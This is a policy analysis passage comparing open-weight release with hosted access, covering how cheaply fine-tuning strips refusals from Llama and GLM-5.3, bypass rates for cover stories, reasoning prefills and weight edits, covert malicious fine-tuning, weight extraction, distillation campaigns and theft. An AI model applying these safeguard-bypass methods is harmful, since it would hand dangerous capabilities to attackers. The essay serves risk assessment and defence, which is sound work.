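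Developers train a language model in two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and acquires most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning, which is much shorter, then teaches it how to respond to users, including which requests to refuse. Fine-tuning mostly changes how the model uses its knowledge, so a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still have the explanation in its weights.

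*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and co-authors, who described fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. A little more training on a related task can restore a hidden ability.

Jailbreaks are evidence for this view. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) reasoned that if rewording a request can produce a dangerous answer, safety training can't have erased the model's ability to give it. They studied Llama 2-Chat, the version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) found that a simple change to the prompt, with no change to the weights, cut the model's refusal rate from nearly 100 per cent to between 35 and 55 per cent.

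Adding refusals to Llama 2-Chat took far more work than removing them. For the first of three stages of safety training, Meta hired over 350 people, who wrote thousands of examples and spent months attacking the model to find its weaknesses. Yang and co-authors trained two sizes of the model on 100 harmful questions and answers, and the altered models gave harmful answers at least 98 per cent of the time. Qi and co-authors trained the smallest size on 10 examples and got a harmful answer to half of their test prompts when they allowed 10 attempts at each.

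Qi's team also found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. A business that adapts a published model to its own work may therefore make it less safe without meaning to.

### Llama 2 for under $200

Gade's team worked on the version of Llama 2-Chat with 13 billion weights, and Lermen's team worked on the largest version, with 70 billion. Lermen's team saved money by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of extra numbers that modify their effect. It rented only one processor.

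Both teams used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions published by other researchers. They thought it was repetitive (24 of the instructions were variations on how to build a bomb), so they also wrote RefusalBench, a set of 783 prompts on subjects from weapons to misinformation.

| | Gade and colleagues | Lermen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 13 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
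| Cost | Under $200 | Under $200 |
| Refusals on AdvBench | From 99% to 2% | From almost all to 1% |
| Refusals on RefusalBench | From almost all to about 0.5% in most categories, 10% for hate speech | From 95% to 0.6% |
| General ability | Broadly similar, slightly worse on most tests | Unchanged or slightly better on two standard tests |

Lermen's team added 103 prompts about copyright, which their training examples had not covered. The altered model still refused only 1.9 per cent of the enlarged set. This suggests that refusal is a fairly general behaviour, which someone can remove without retraining the model on every forbidden subject.

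All three members of Lermen's team also worked on Gade's study, so neither study is an independent check on the other. Gade's team did take some care over measurement, hiring three contractors to grade the RefusalBench answers without knowing which model had written them. The graders disagreed about 3 per cent of the cases. An evaluator also rated the altered model's answers as moderately to very helpful.

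These tests measure how easily a safeguard can be removed, but give little indication of how much harm it was preventing. Lermen's team considered the misuse risk from the models of the time limited. Llama 2's refusals weren't much of an obstacle, because Meta had also published versions without refusal training. Other developers had already posted an "uncensored" Llama 2 model that refused 13 per cent of the AdvBench prompts, so the $200 version was more compliant but hardly a new kind of model.

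The price then fell. *Badllama 3* (2024) describes using standard methods to remove refusals from Meta's next generation of models. It puts the cost at less than 50 cents for the version with 8 billion weights and less than $2.50 for the one with 70 billion. The smaller model took half an hour on a free online service. The changes can be saved as an add-on file of under 100 megabytes, which other people can attach to their own copies of the model. The 8-billion-weight model itself takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

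### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

Llama 2 was weak by today's standards. GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August 2026 after a two-week hold, is much more capable. In one of Anthropic's tests, it built a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56.

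Anthropic's researchers also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The breakdown and costs below come from Vonk's (2026) account of the test in *Open weights, no brakes*. Anthropic ran 50 trials of each variant.

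| Kind of bypass | How often GLM-5.3 complied | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| A cover story presenting the attack as a security exercise | 64% | Any, including a chat window |
| Supplying the start of the model's own reasoning | 92% | The weights, or a host that allows it |
| Editing the weights to remove refusals | 100% | The weights |

Fifty trials give only a rough estimate. If the trials were independent, a score of 64 per cent would be consistent with a true rate from about 50 to 76 per cent, and a perfect score would be consistent with a true rate as low as 93 per cent. The ranking of the first and third methods is still reliable.

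The 64 per cent figure suggests that many people wouldn't need to remove the safeguards. Someone whose cover story fails can try again. If each attempt had an independent 64 per cent chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 95 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that rejects a story once may well reject it again. Still, the easiest bypass takes only the time needed to write a cover story.

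Editing GLM-5.3's weights took about 2,200 processor-hours, or roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600, or $1,200. The model refused over 90 per cent of clearly harmful requests before the edit and between 2 and 12 per cent afterwards, so the perfect score in the simulated attacks didn't extend to every kind of request. Its score on science questions didn't fall. Other people had posted altered copies of the model online within days of its release.

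The $4,400 for GLM-5.3 is far more than the $2.50 it cost to remove Llama 3's safeguards two years earlier. Much of the difference is probably due to the model's size, since GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware. The gap between Anthropic's two estimates suggests that some of it is the cost of learning how to remove the safeguards. These sums exclude the wages of the people doing the work, who in this case were specialists.

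Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk, who usually argues for running models locally, notes that Anthropic doesn't mention the two-week hold and writes that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". GLM-5.3 did have refusals when it was published, but they were easy to get around.

Fasano and colleagues write that the same attacks did not succeed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. But customers can try only one of the three methods on Claude, the cover story. They can't write the start of the model's reasoning through Anthropic's API, and they don't have the weights to edit. Claude's resistance to the cover story is some evidence about its safeguards, but the other two methods fail because Anthropic hosts the model.

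The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models but doesn't sell them, was milder about the previous model than Anthropic was about GLM-5.3. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes that model's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". FAR.AI's success against DeepSeek-V4-Pro also suggests that GLM-5.3 isn't unusually weak for an open-weight model.

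### Removal, training and running costs

Someone who could never have trained Llama 2 13B or GLM-5.3 can easily afford to change its behaviour. Gade and colleagues estimated the computing cost of training Llama 2 13B at about $553,000, so their $200 was less than 1/2,700 of that. Anthropic's comparison doesn't include what Z.ai spent to train GLM-5.3. If it was $10 million, an invented and deliberately low figure, $4,400 would be about 1/2,300 of the training cost.

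Running the model costs more than altering it. Anthropic's figures work out at $2 per processor-hour. At that price, renting a machine with eight processors would cost $384 a day, or about $11,500 a month. The $4,400 edit would cost as much as eleven and a half days' rent, and the $1,200 edit as much as three. If the group bought the processors instead, the edit would be an even smaller share of its spending.

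Hardware is therefore the more serious obstacle, and anyone who can afford the hardware can also afford to remove the refusals. Smaller models need less hardware and may still be dangerous. In another of Anthropic's sessions, GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome bug into a working series of attacks with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices.

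Sharing an altered copy also spreads the cost of altering it. If a thousand people download it, a $4,400 edit works out to $4.40 per person. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

The earlier comparison between hosting and release was based on the assumption that removing safeguards takes no money or effort. That is nearly right for people who can run a large model themselves. It is less accurate for people who rely on a company to run the model, because the company can add its own filters and refuse to serve altered copies.

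The same edit also exposes more dangerous abilities in some models than in others. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from FAR.AI, reports tests on Llama 3 models in which larger models showed greater dangerous abilities once their safeguards were removed. A developer that publishes a stronger model with refusals that are just as easy to remove is therefore relying on them to guard against greater danger.

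### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can't stop someone with the weights from fine-tuning them, but they might be able to make harmful fine-tuning fail. In tamper-resistant training, the developer attacks the model during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks stop working. A related method called circuit breaking is meant to scramble the model's internal activations for harmful text while leaving those for ordinary text unchanged.

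Tamirisa and co-authors developed TAR, one of the best-known methods. Two later teams, led by Qi and by Che, found that it withstood fine-tuning poorly. It also made the models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because it was expensive and delicate to use, but they included circuit breaking, which had done best in Che's comparison.

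The other methods haven't lasted much better. O'Brien's team says attackers can consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred fine-tuning steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) or fewer. "Unlearning", which tries to delete particular knowledge from a finished model, can also be reversed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough.

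These methods start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge and try to make it inaccessible. Since the knowledge is usually still there, an attacker needs to find only one way back to it. A developer that publishes the weights also has to choose its defence before release, while attackers can try new methods for years against a file that will never change. The cost of altering Llama models fell between 2023 and 2024, which shows how quickly attacks can improve.

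Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. On that view, a safeguard counts as lasting if it makes tampering too burdensome for most people. A method that raised the cost from $4,400 to $4 million would be very useful even though a government could still pay, but none of the methods above has come close to such an increase.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

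A developer can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this for biology.

The team filtered the data in two stages. A program first checked each document against a list of terms associated with dangerous biology and kept those containing fewer than two, which were about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents. A small language model then classified the rest to determine which to remove. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. In a stricter version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document containing two or more of the terms.

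They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered versions of 550 billion tokens of text. They measured the results with a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats. The questions are harmless, so the test is a proxy for dangerous knowledge and doesn't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

The filtered models scored poorly on this test but matched the unfiltered model on general tests. The team then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training.

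This is the best result so far for a safeguard inside the weights, but the models were small, and the team stopped training when the unfiltered model answered half the test questions correctly. Guessing among four answers would get a quarter right, so even that model didn't know very much. A larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents that slip through, and Casper and colleagues say it's unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. They add that the filter removed many harmless documents.

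300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the models' training text. A safeguard ten times as resistant as a very weak one can still be affordable to overcome, at least for someone who has the right texts. Collecting hundreds of millions of tokens of specialist material may be harder than paying for the computing.

Filtering keeps a model from memorising certain information, but O'Brien's team found that filtered models could still use that information when it was put in the prompt, as a search tool would do. Someone running released weights can attach a search tool or supply their own documents. Circuit breaking gave some protection against this, so the two methods work better together. But none of the defences stopped an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

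The safeguards team at the UK government's AI Security Institute has rated these and other methods in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, which presents the ratings as the researchers' best guesses.

| Method | The Institute's judgement |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | One of the two most important methods; can be over ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added later |
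| Audits with full access to the model | The other most important method; measures the risk before release |
| Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | Dozens of examples can undo it in minutes |
| Filters supplied alongside the weights | Trivial to disable, but useful against accidents and unskilled misusers |
| Marks in the weights that identify a model | Removable with some effort, but useful for tracing |
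| Withdrawing and replacing a model | Can't recall copies, but can slow their spread |

The Institute's staff helped write "Deep Ignorance", so its high opinion of filtering isn't an independent endorsement. The Institute also cites similar findings from Anthropic, whose researchers used filtering to reduce harmful abilities while keeping useful ones. An audit adds no protection by itself, but a developer can use one to find out whether a model's refusals are hiding abilities too dangerous to release. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for this purpose.

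### Which dangers filtering can reduce

Leaving knowledge out of a model's training data helps most when a harmful task depends on a large body of specialised information that few ordinary users need. Making a biological weapon is the clearest example. A model trained without the relevant virology can't easily reconstruct it from other subjects, and brief fine-tuning won't supply it. Most people who use the model for letters or spreadsheets won't notice the gap, though a virologist might.

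Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems better at preventing complex harms, such as help with weapons, than at stopping a model from producing offensive text. Insults require no specialist knowledge, and a model can learn to write them from almost any large collection of text. Casper and colleagues likewise find that filtering doesn't give lasting control over a model's toxicity or its tendency to refuse requests. Filtering has also failed for some very narrow scientific subjects.

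Hacking is the hardest case for filtering because it draws on general programming skill. To exploit a flaw in a browser, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles unexpected input, and write a program that takes advantage of the mistake. Repairing the flaw requires nearly all of the same skills. Lermen and colleagues noted in 2023 that filtering doesn't deal with abilities that have both good and bad uses. Developers also have a commercial reason not to weaken their models' coding ability, since customers pay for it.

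A developer could remove only the material written for attackers from the training data, such as tutorials on breaking into systems. But Casper's team list as open questions whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive work, and whether a model might still develop a dangerous ability from harmless data. If a capable programmer can work out an attack from first principles, a capable coding model may be able to as well.

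Developers therefore have no durable way to make a model refuse requests that draw on GLM-5.3's most worrying ability, and no tested way to leave the underlying knowledge out of the model. A developer that wants to publish a model with strong coding skills has to assume that attackers will be able to use all of those skills.

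## Do lower levels of access leak nearly as much?

Removing the refusals from released weights costs little, so hosting a model is much safer than releasing it only if the host's controls are harder to get around. Outsiders can use prompts to get past a hosted model's refusals, fine-tune the refusals away on the host's machines, calculate some of the weights from the model's answers, train a copy on those answers, or steal the weights. The risk from each method depends on what gets out, what it costs, whether the host can detect or stop it, and whether the leak can be undone.

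### Jailbreaks

How often jailbreaks succeed depends heavily on the host. FAR.AI's jailbreaks nearly always worked through DeepSeek's API, while the simple techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Anthropic's Claude models.

Prompt injection, a related attack that usually hides instructions in material the model reads, has a longer record. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) collected developers' own tests of models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each had about a 7 per cent chance of success. A host that closed the account after three tries would then have cut the attacker's chance to 19 per cent, but someone running downloaded weights can keep trying for as long as they like.

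Anthropic has described how it closed a jailbreak of Fable 5. It released the model on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that read each exchange and stop the model from answering if the request looks dangerous. Anthropic wants them to block requests to write ransomware, for example, and requests to develop exploits, although security professionals do the latter legitimately when a client hires them to test its defences. As a safety margin, the classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless.

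Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak that led to the June export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5. The jailbreak got past the model's safeguards, but it produced only what people could already get elsewhere.

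By 30 June, 18 days after the directive, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The 99 per cent figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported, not to new ones. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but it considers a fully jailbreak-proof model "probably impossible".

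People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. A hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information out of Fable 5 on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the hacker's post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems.

### Grading a jailbreak

Partly to settle such disputes, Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The score depends on four things:

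- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find out about it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall, however well it works. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have scored highly then, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

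That is a sensible way to decide which reports to deal with first, but it has the same weakness that Bengio and colleagues found in marginal risk. If a company publishes the weights of a model that is good at hacking, the scale then rates jailbreaks of hosted models with similar skills as less severe, even though nobody is safer.

The draft also lets a company raise the score of a jailbreak that it can't fix soon. On this reasoning, the same jailbreak is more serious in a downloaded model than in a hosted one.

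### Where blocked users go

Strong safeguards on one model can lead people to use a weaker one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher outside the United States who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu viruses to mammals. The researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two weaker models, because Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked such work on its stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the models gave mainly clerical help. The safeguards limited how much the AI could contribute to the research, but didn't stop it.

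A platform serving dozens of life scientists, some of them at military institutions, sent the questions Claude refused to answer to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic also found spies and criminals using Claude to break into computer systems. One group, whose methods resembled those of Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it. All the hacking cases Anthropic found involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos. So hosted models have leaked serious help to capable attackers, but the amount of help can vary widely between models from the same company.

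### Fine-tuning on the host's machines

In 2023 a customer could train a hosted model to stop refusing harmful requests about as cheaply as someone with the weights could. Besides Llama 2, Qi and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API. Ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from about 2 per cent to 89 per cent, and the training cost less than 20 cents. Zhan and colleagues did the same to GPT-4, the strongest model OpenAI then offered, with 340 examples. It then gave harmful answers about 95 per cent of the time, and the researchers estimated the total cost at under $245.

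A host can respond by screening the training examples. Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) got around this in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* by using examples that each looked harmless. Their fine-tuned GPT-4 acted on harmful instructions 99 per cent of the time, and neither inspecting the training data nor safety-testing the finished model detected the attack. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reported that modern moderation blocked many earlier attacks, but that a newer method still made models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic comply fully with dangerous requests.

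Screening fine-tuning data is also hard because training can have effects that the examples don't suggest. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice about unrelated subjects. A reviewer who checked those training examples only for dangerous biology would have approved them.

These experiments show that hosted fine-tuning can make a model's own refusals almost useless. But the host can still withdraw the altered model, and the customer has no copy to keep using. The studies also don't measure how many customers remove refusals this way, so the researchers' 99 per cent success rate is weak evidence of the total harm.

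### Calculating weights from answers

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered weights from the last layer of a language model through a commercial API. That layer turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens the model might produce next. Because all the scores come from the same short list, they follow a pattern, and someone who collects enough of them can work out the list's length and the layer's weights, apart from an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

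The team recovered this layer from two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. It estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost up to $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

The last layer is a small part of any large model. In the largest version of GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published, it would contain 12,288 × 50,257 numbers, or about 618 million, which is 0.35 per cent of the model's 175 billion weights. Nobody can run a model with only its last layer, so the attack revealed a trade secret (the model's internal width) but very little that would help a criminal. The attack does support the earlier warning that interfaces which return activations or gradients need careful design, since they give users far more data to calculate with.

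### Distillation

Distillation has turned out to be a much bigger leak. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. Asia Times quotes his memo as describing tens of thousands of proxy accounts that hid who was querying the models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

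By September, Anthropic was reporting on seven companies. Its counts for five of them, over periods of two weeks to three months, total more than 189 million exchanges. Alibaba accounted for over 151 million. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another. The companies especially wanted Claude's reasoning, the step-by-step working before an answer, because it is valuable training material. Anthropic hides most of this working from customers, but some of the companies found ways to recover it.

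The host can therefore detect a good deal of distillation and make it harder. Z.ai tried to copy Fable 5's hacking skills before it released GLM-5.3, but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its researchers then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because they considered those safeguards weaker. Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos 5, which only selected organisations can use. Tighter access reduced this leak, though for Fable 5 it mostly shifted the copying to other models.

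A distilled copy doesn't inherit the original's safeguards, and whoever trains it decides whether to add any. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when few of the copied answers concern those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If that is right, a host can't solve the problem by filtering out dangerous answers.

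It is less clear how good the copies are. Kratsios asserts in his memo that they don't match the original's full performance and only appear comparable on selected tests. The day after the memo came out, Lebovic (2026) published a counterexample in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. He tested models on ten hacking scenarios that used vulnerabilities his team had found and never made public. GLM 5.1, which Z.ai had allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6. The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better than both.

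Lebovic's result shows that a model trained this way can outperform the one it learned from. But such a model must have learned something elsewhere, so distillation might never have been the main source of GLM 5.1's skill. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* pointed out that the public record didn't show how central distillation was to any particular company's work.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI gave a much more confident answer. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The advisory is careless in places. It says that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 using models that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but those two models were released after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies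 may have good evidence that they can't publish, but their list of source models can't be right as it stands.

They say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5, as it did in June, but neither company can take back whatever Kimi K3 learned from it.

### Theft

Someone who steals a hosted model's weights gets everything a public release would have given them. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) of the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. They defined five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the most capable governments. They concluded that AI companies couldn't reach the highest level without years of work and help from national security agencies.

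Bengio and colleagues noted that no thefts have been publicly confirmed, but that is weak reassurance, since a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet. Criminals have started to try too. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that tricked an AI vendor's testing system into handing over the keys it used to access several companies' models. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to use an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. It did get other customers' API keys, which a host can cancel.

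Even a fairly high risk of theft adds much less expected harm than a release. Suppose, as an invented figure, that there is a 5 per cent chance each year of someone stealing a model's weights and publishing them. Over a replacement time of 93 days, the chance is about 1.3 per cent. The theft would also come halfway through that period on average, so the expected harm is under 1 per cent of what publishing on the first day would cause. The expected harm from hosting would come close to that of release only if theft were nearly certain and quick. A thief who keeps the weights secret is a different danger. A foreign army, for example, could do serious harm with a stolen model even if nobody else got a copy.

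### What the host can and cannot undo

| Route | What gets out | Cost to the outsider | Can the host see it? | Can the host stop it? | Does it stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Answers the model should have refused | From minutes of work on a weak host to far more on Fable 5 | Often, if it keeps records | Usually one technique at a time | Saved answers do, but the supply can end |
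| Hosted fine-tuning | Use of a variant with few refusals | Under 20 cents to $245 in 2023 | It has the training examples, but they can look harmless | Yes, by deleting the variant or ending the service | Saved answers do; the variant doesn't |
| Calculating weights | One layer | Under $20 for two small models | Yes, as unusual requests | Largely | Yes, but nobody can run it |
| Distillation | A copy of some abilities, without the safeguards | Up to millions of exchanges, plus training | Partly | So far it has only slowed it | Yes, and for everyone once the copier publishes |
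| Theft | The whole model | Probably high for a well-guarded company | Perhaps not until the weights appear | Only beforehand | Yes |

A host can still limit the damage from jailbreaks and hosted fine-tuning after it discovers them, but not the damage from theft or distillation. As long as Moonshot or DeepSeek keeps a distilled model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model, but the company whose model it copied cannot. Once the copier publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them. Ordinary hosted access therefore carries some risk of the same permanent outcome as release, and that risk depends on other companies' choices.

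People who doubt that release is special are right that an API doesn't keep a model's abilities contained indefinitely. But the route that leaks most does lasting harm to the public mainly because someone eventually publishes weights, which supports the view that release is different.

### How large L would have to be

In the earlier comparison, release does T / (L × (d + r)) times as much harm as hosting. Suppose "nearly as much" means that hosting does at least 80 per cent of the harm of release. If the replacement time (T) is 93 days, and discovering the misuse and withdrawing the model (d + r) takes 32 days, L would have to be at least 2.3, but it can't be more than 1 even if the host's filters do nothing. So a host that discovers misuse and withdraws the model within about a month leaks much less than a release would.

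But when some customers misuse a model, hosts ban those customers and rarely withdraw the model. If the model stays online until a replacement appears, the ratio is 1/L, and the claim holds if at least 80 per cent of harmful use gets through.

Banning accounts lowers L only if the host does it quickly. One of the criminals in Anthropic's report used a single stolen API key for about three weeks, and a political hacker ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys. An attacker who keeps each account for three weeks and takes three days to replace it has access about 88 per cent of the time. If the host banned each account after one day, the attacker would have access 25 per cent of the time.

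On the evidence so far, L could well have exceeded 0.8 for people who knew how to jailbreak DeepSeek's API in May 2026. L would be lower for all would-be misusers, because some give up at the first refusal. For hacking with Fable 5, L is probably far below 0.8. For research on new toxins, which could produce painkillers or poisons, L may be close to 1 even at Anthropic, because it designed its classifiers to let most such work through.

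An attacker can also choose between hosts. If two companies offer equally capable models and one has an L of 0.1 and the other 0.9, the careful company's controls protect people only from attackers who don't switch to the other. A low L helps most when a model has a dangerous capability that no loosely guarded model has.

None of these figures includes distillation, which can matter more than all the leaked answers. Suppose that an equally capable open-weight model would take 180 days to appear without distillation and 93 days with it. Nobody has measured the real difference. Publishing the original would then add 180 days of unrestricted use. Hosting it with tight controls (an L of 0.1 over 32 days) would add the equivalent of about 90 days, made up of 3.2 days from leaked answers and the 87 days by which the copy came early. Release would therefore do only twice as much harm as hosting,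 compared with 56 times as much if there were no distillation.

If the copy did only half as much harm per day as the original, release would be about four times as harmful as hosting. Either way, the estimate depends far more on how much time distillation saves than on how well the host filters its answers. It assumes that the copier publishes its weights and adds no effective safeguards.

### Misuse that nobody detects

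All the evidence about real misuse of hosted models comes from people who got caught. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. To calculate L, we would also need to know how many similar accounts Anthropic missed and how many people its safeguards turned away.

Some misuse is hard to detect by design. An attacker using a stolen key appears to be the company that owns the key. Networks that resell access mix distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. The platform for life scientists sent its requests through a service that promised to keep no record of them. Some businesses want that promise for good privacy reasons, but a host that makes it is less able to monitor use.

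Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba suggest how uncertain even the detected total can be. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports a letter to two US senators in which Anthropic put the campaign at 28.8 million exchanges from April to June 2026. In September, Anthropic gave a figure of over 151 million for May to July. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so the extra 122 million would have taken at least 41 days even at that rate. Unless Alibaba stayed near that rate from about 20 June to the end of July, Anthropic's first count either missed much of the campaign or measured something different.

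Hosts could estimate how many misusers they miss in the way biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake. Biologists mark some fish, release them and check how many of the fish in a second catch are marked. Anthropic found its 832 accounts through both automated safeguards and human investigators. Suppose, as an invented example, that the safeguards found 600 of them, the investigators found 300, and 68 were on both lists. The investigators would then have found about 11 per cent of the accounts that the safeguards caught. If they also found 11 per cent of all misusers, their 300 would imply a total of about 2,650, and Anthropic would have missed about 1,800.

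The true number would probably be higher still, because both methods are likely to catch the same careless people. A host could test its detection by hiring people to pose as misusers and counting how many it catches, but this would only measure its success against the tricks those testers know, which may not include those of a competent intelligence service.

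## Has irreversible release changed the amount of harm?

Publishing weights has added to at least one serious harm, the production of sexual images of children. In cybersecurity, researchers have measured the capabilities of open-weight models but know much less about how attackers have used them.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

In October 2022 the AI company Runway published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. Stability AI, which had supplied the computing power, had been holding the model back because of safety concerns. It asked Hugging Face to take the model down but soon dropped the request.

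A year later the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery and gets it removed, studied a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 images most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. They warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed to make such images offline, where nobody would notice. Some offenders had fine-tuned models on pictures of real victims to make new images of them.

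In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, included links to child abuse material. Thiel called Stable Diffusion 1.5 the most popular model for generating explicit images. He recommended that, where possible, websites stop distributing versions of it without added safeguards.

Runway deleted the model from Hugging Face in August 2024, 22 months after publishing it, and described the deletion as the planned retirement of old research. Another account put a copy on the same site. Unlike LLaMA or WizardLM-2, this model had a documented use in serious crime before Runway withdrew it. Thiel had identified the problem and proposed a remedy, but nobody could apply it to the copies offenders already had.

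Newer models didn't make Stable Diffusion 1.5 obsolete for offenders. Stability AI released version 2.0 only a month later, but the company had filtered most sexual images out of the training data, and many users complained and kept the older model. For people who want explicit images, the replacement time T therefore doesn't end when a better image generator comes out if it can't easily make them.

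In May 2024 the US Justice Department charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. It cited as evidence prompts that investigators had found on his laptop.

Hosted image generators can quickly cause this kind of harm too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Under pressure from several governments, xAI restricted the feature in January, which was late but covered all users.

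The IWF found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The increase doesn't show how much of the harm depends on published weights, because a finished video rarely shows which model made it. The IWF also counts only the videos its analysts find.

### How good GLM-5.3 is at hacking

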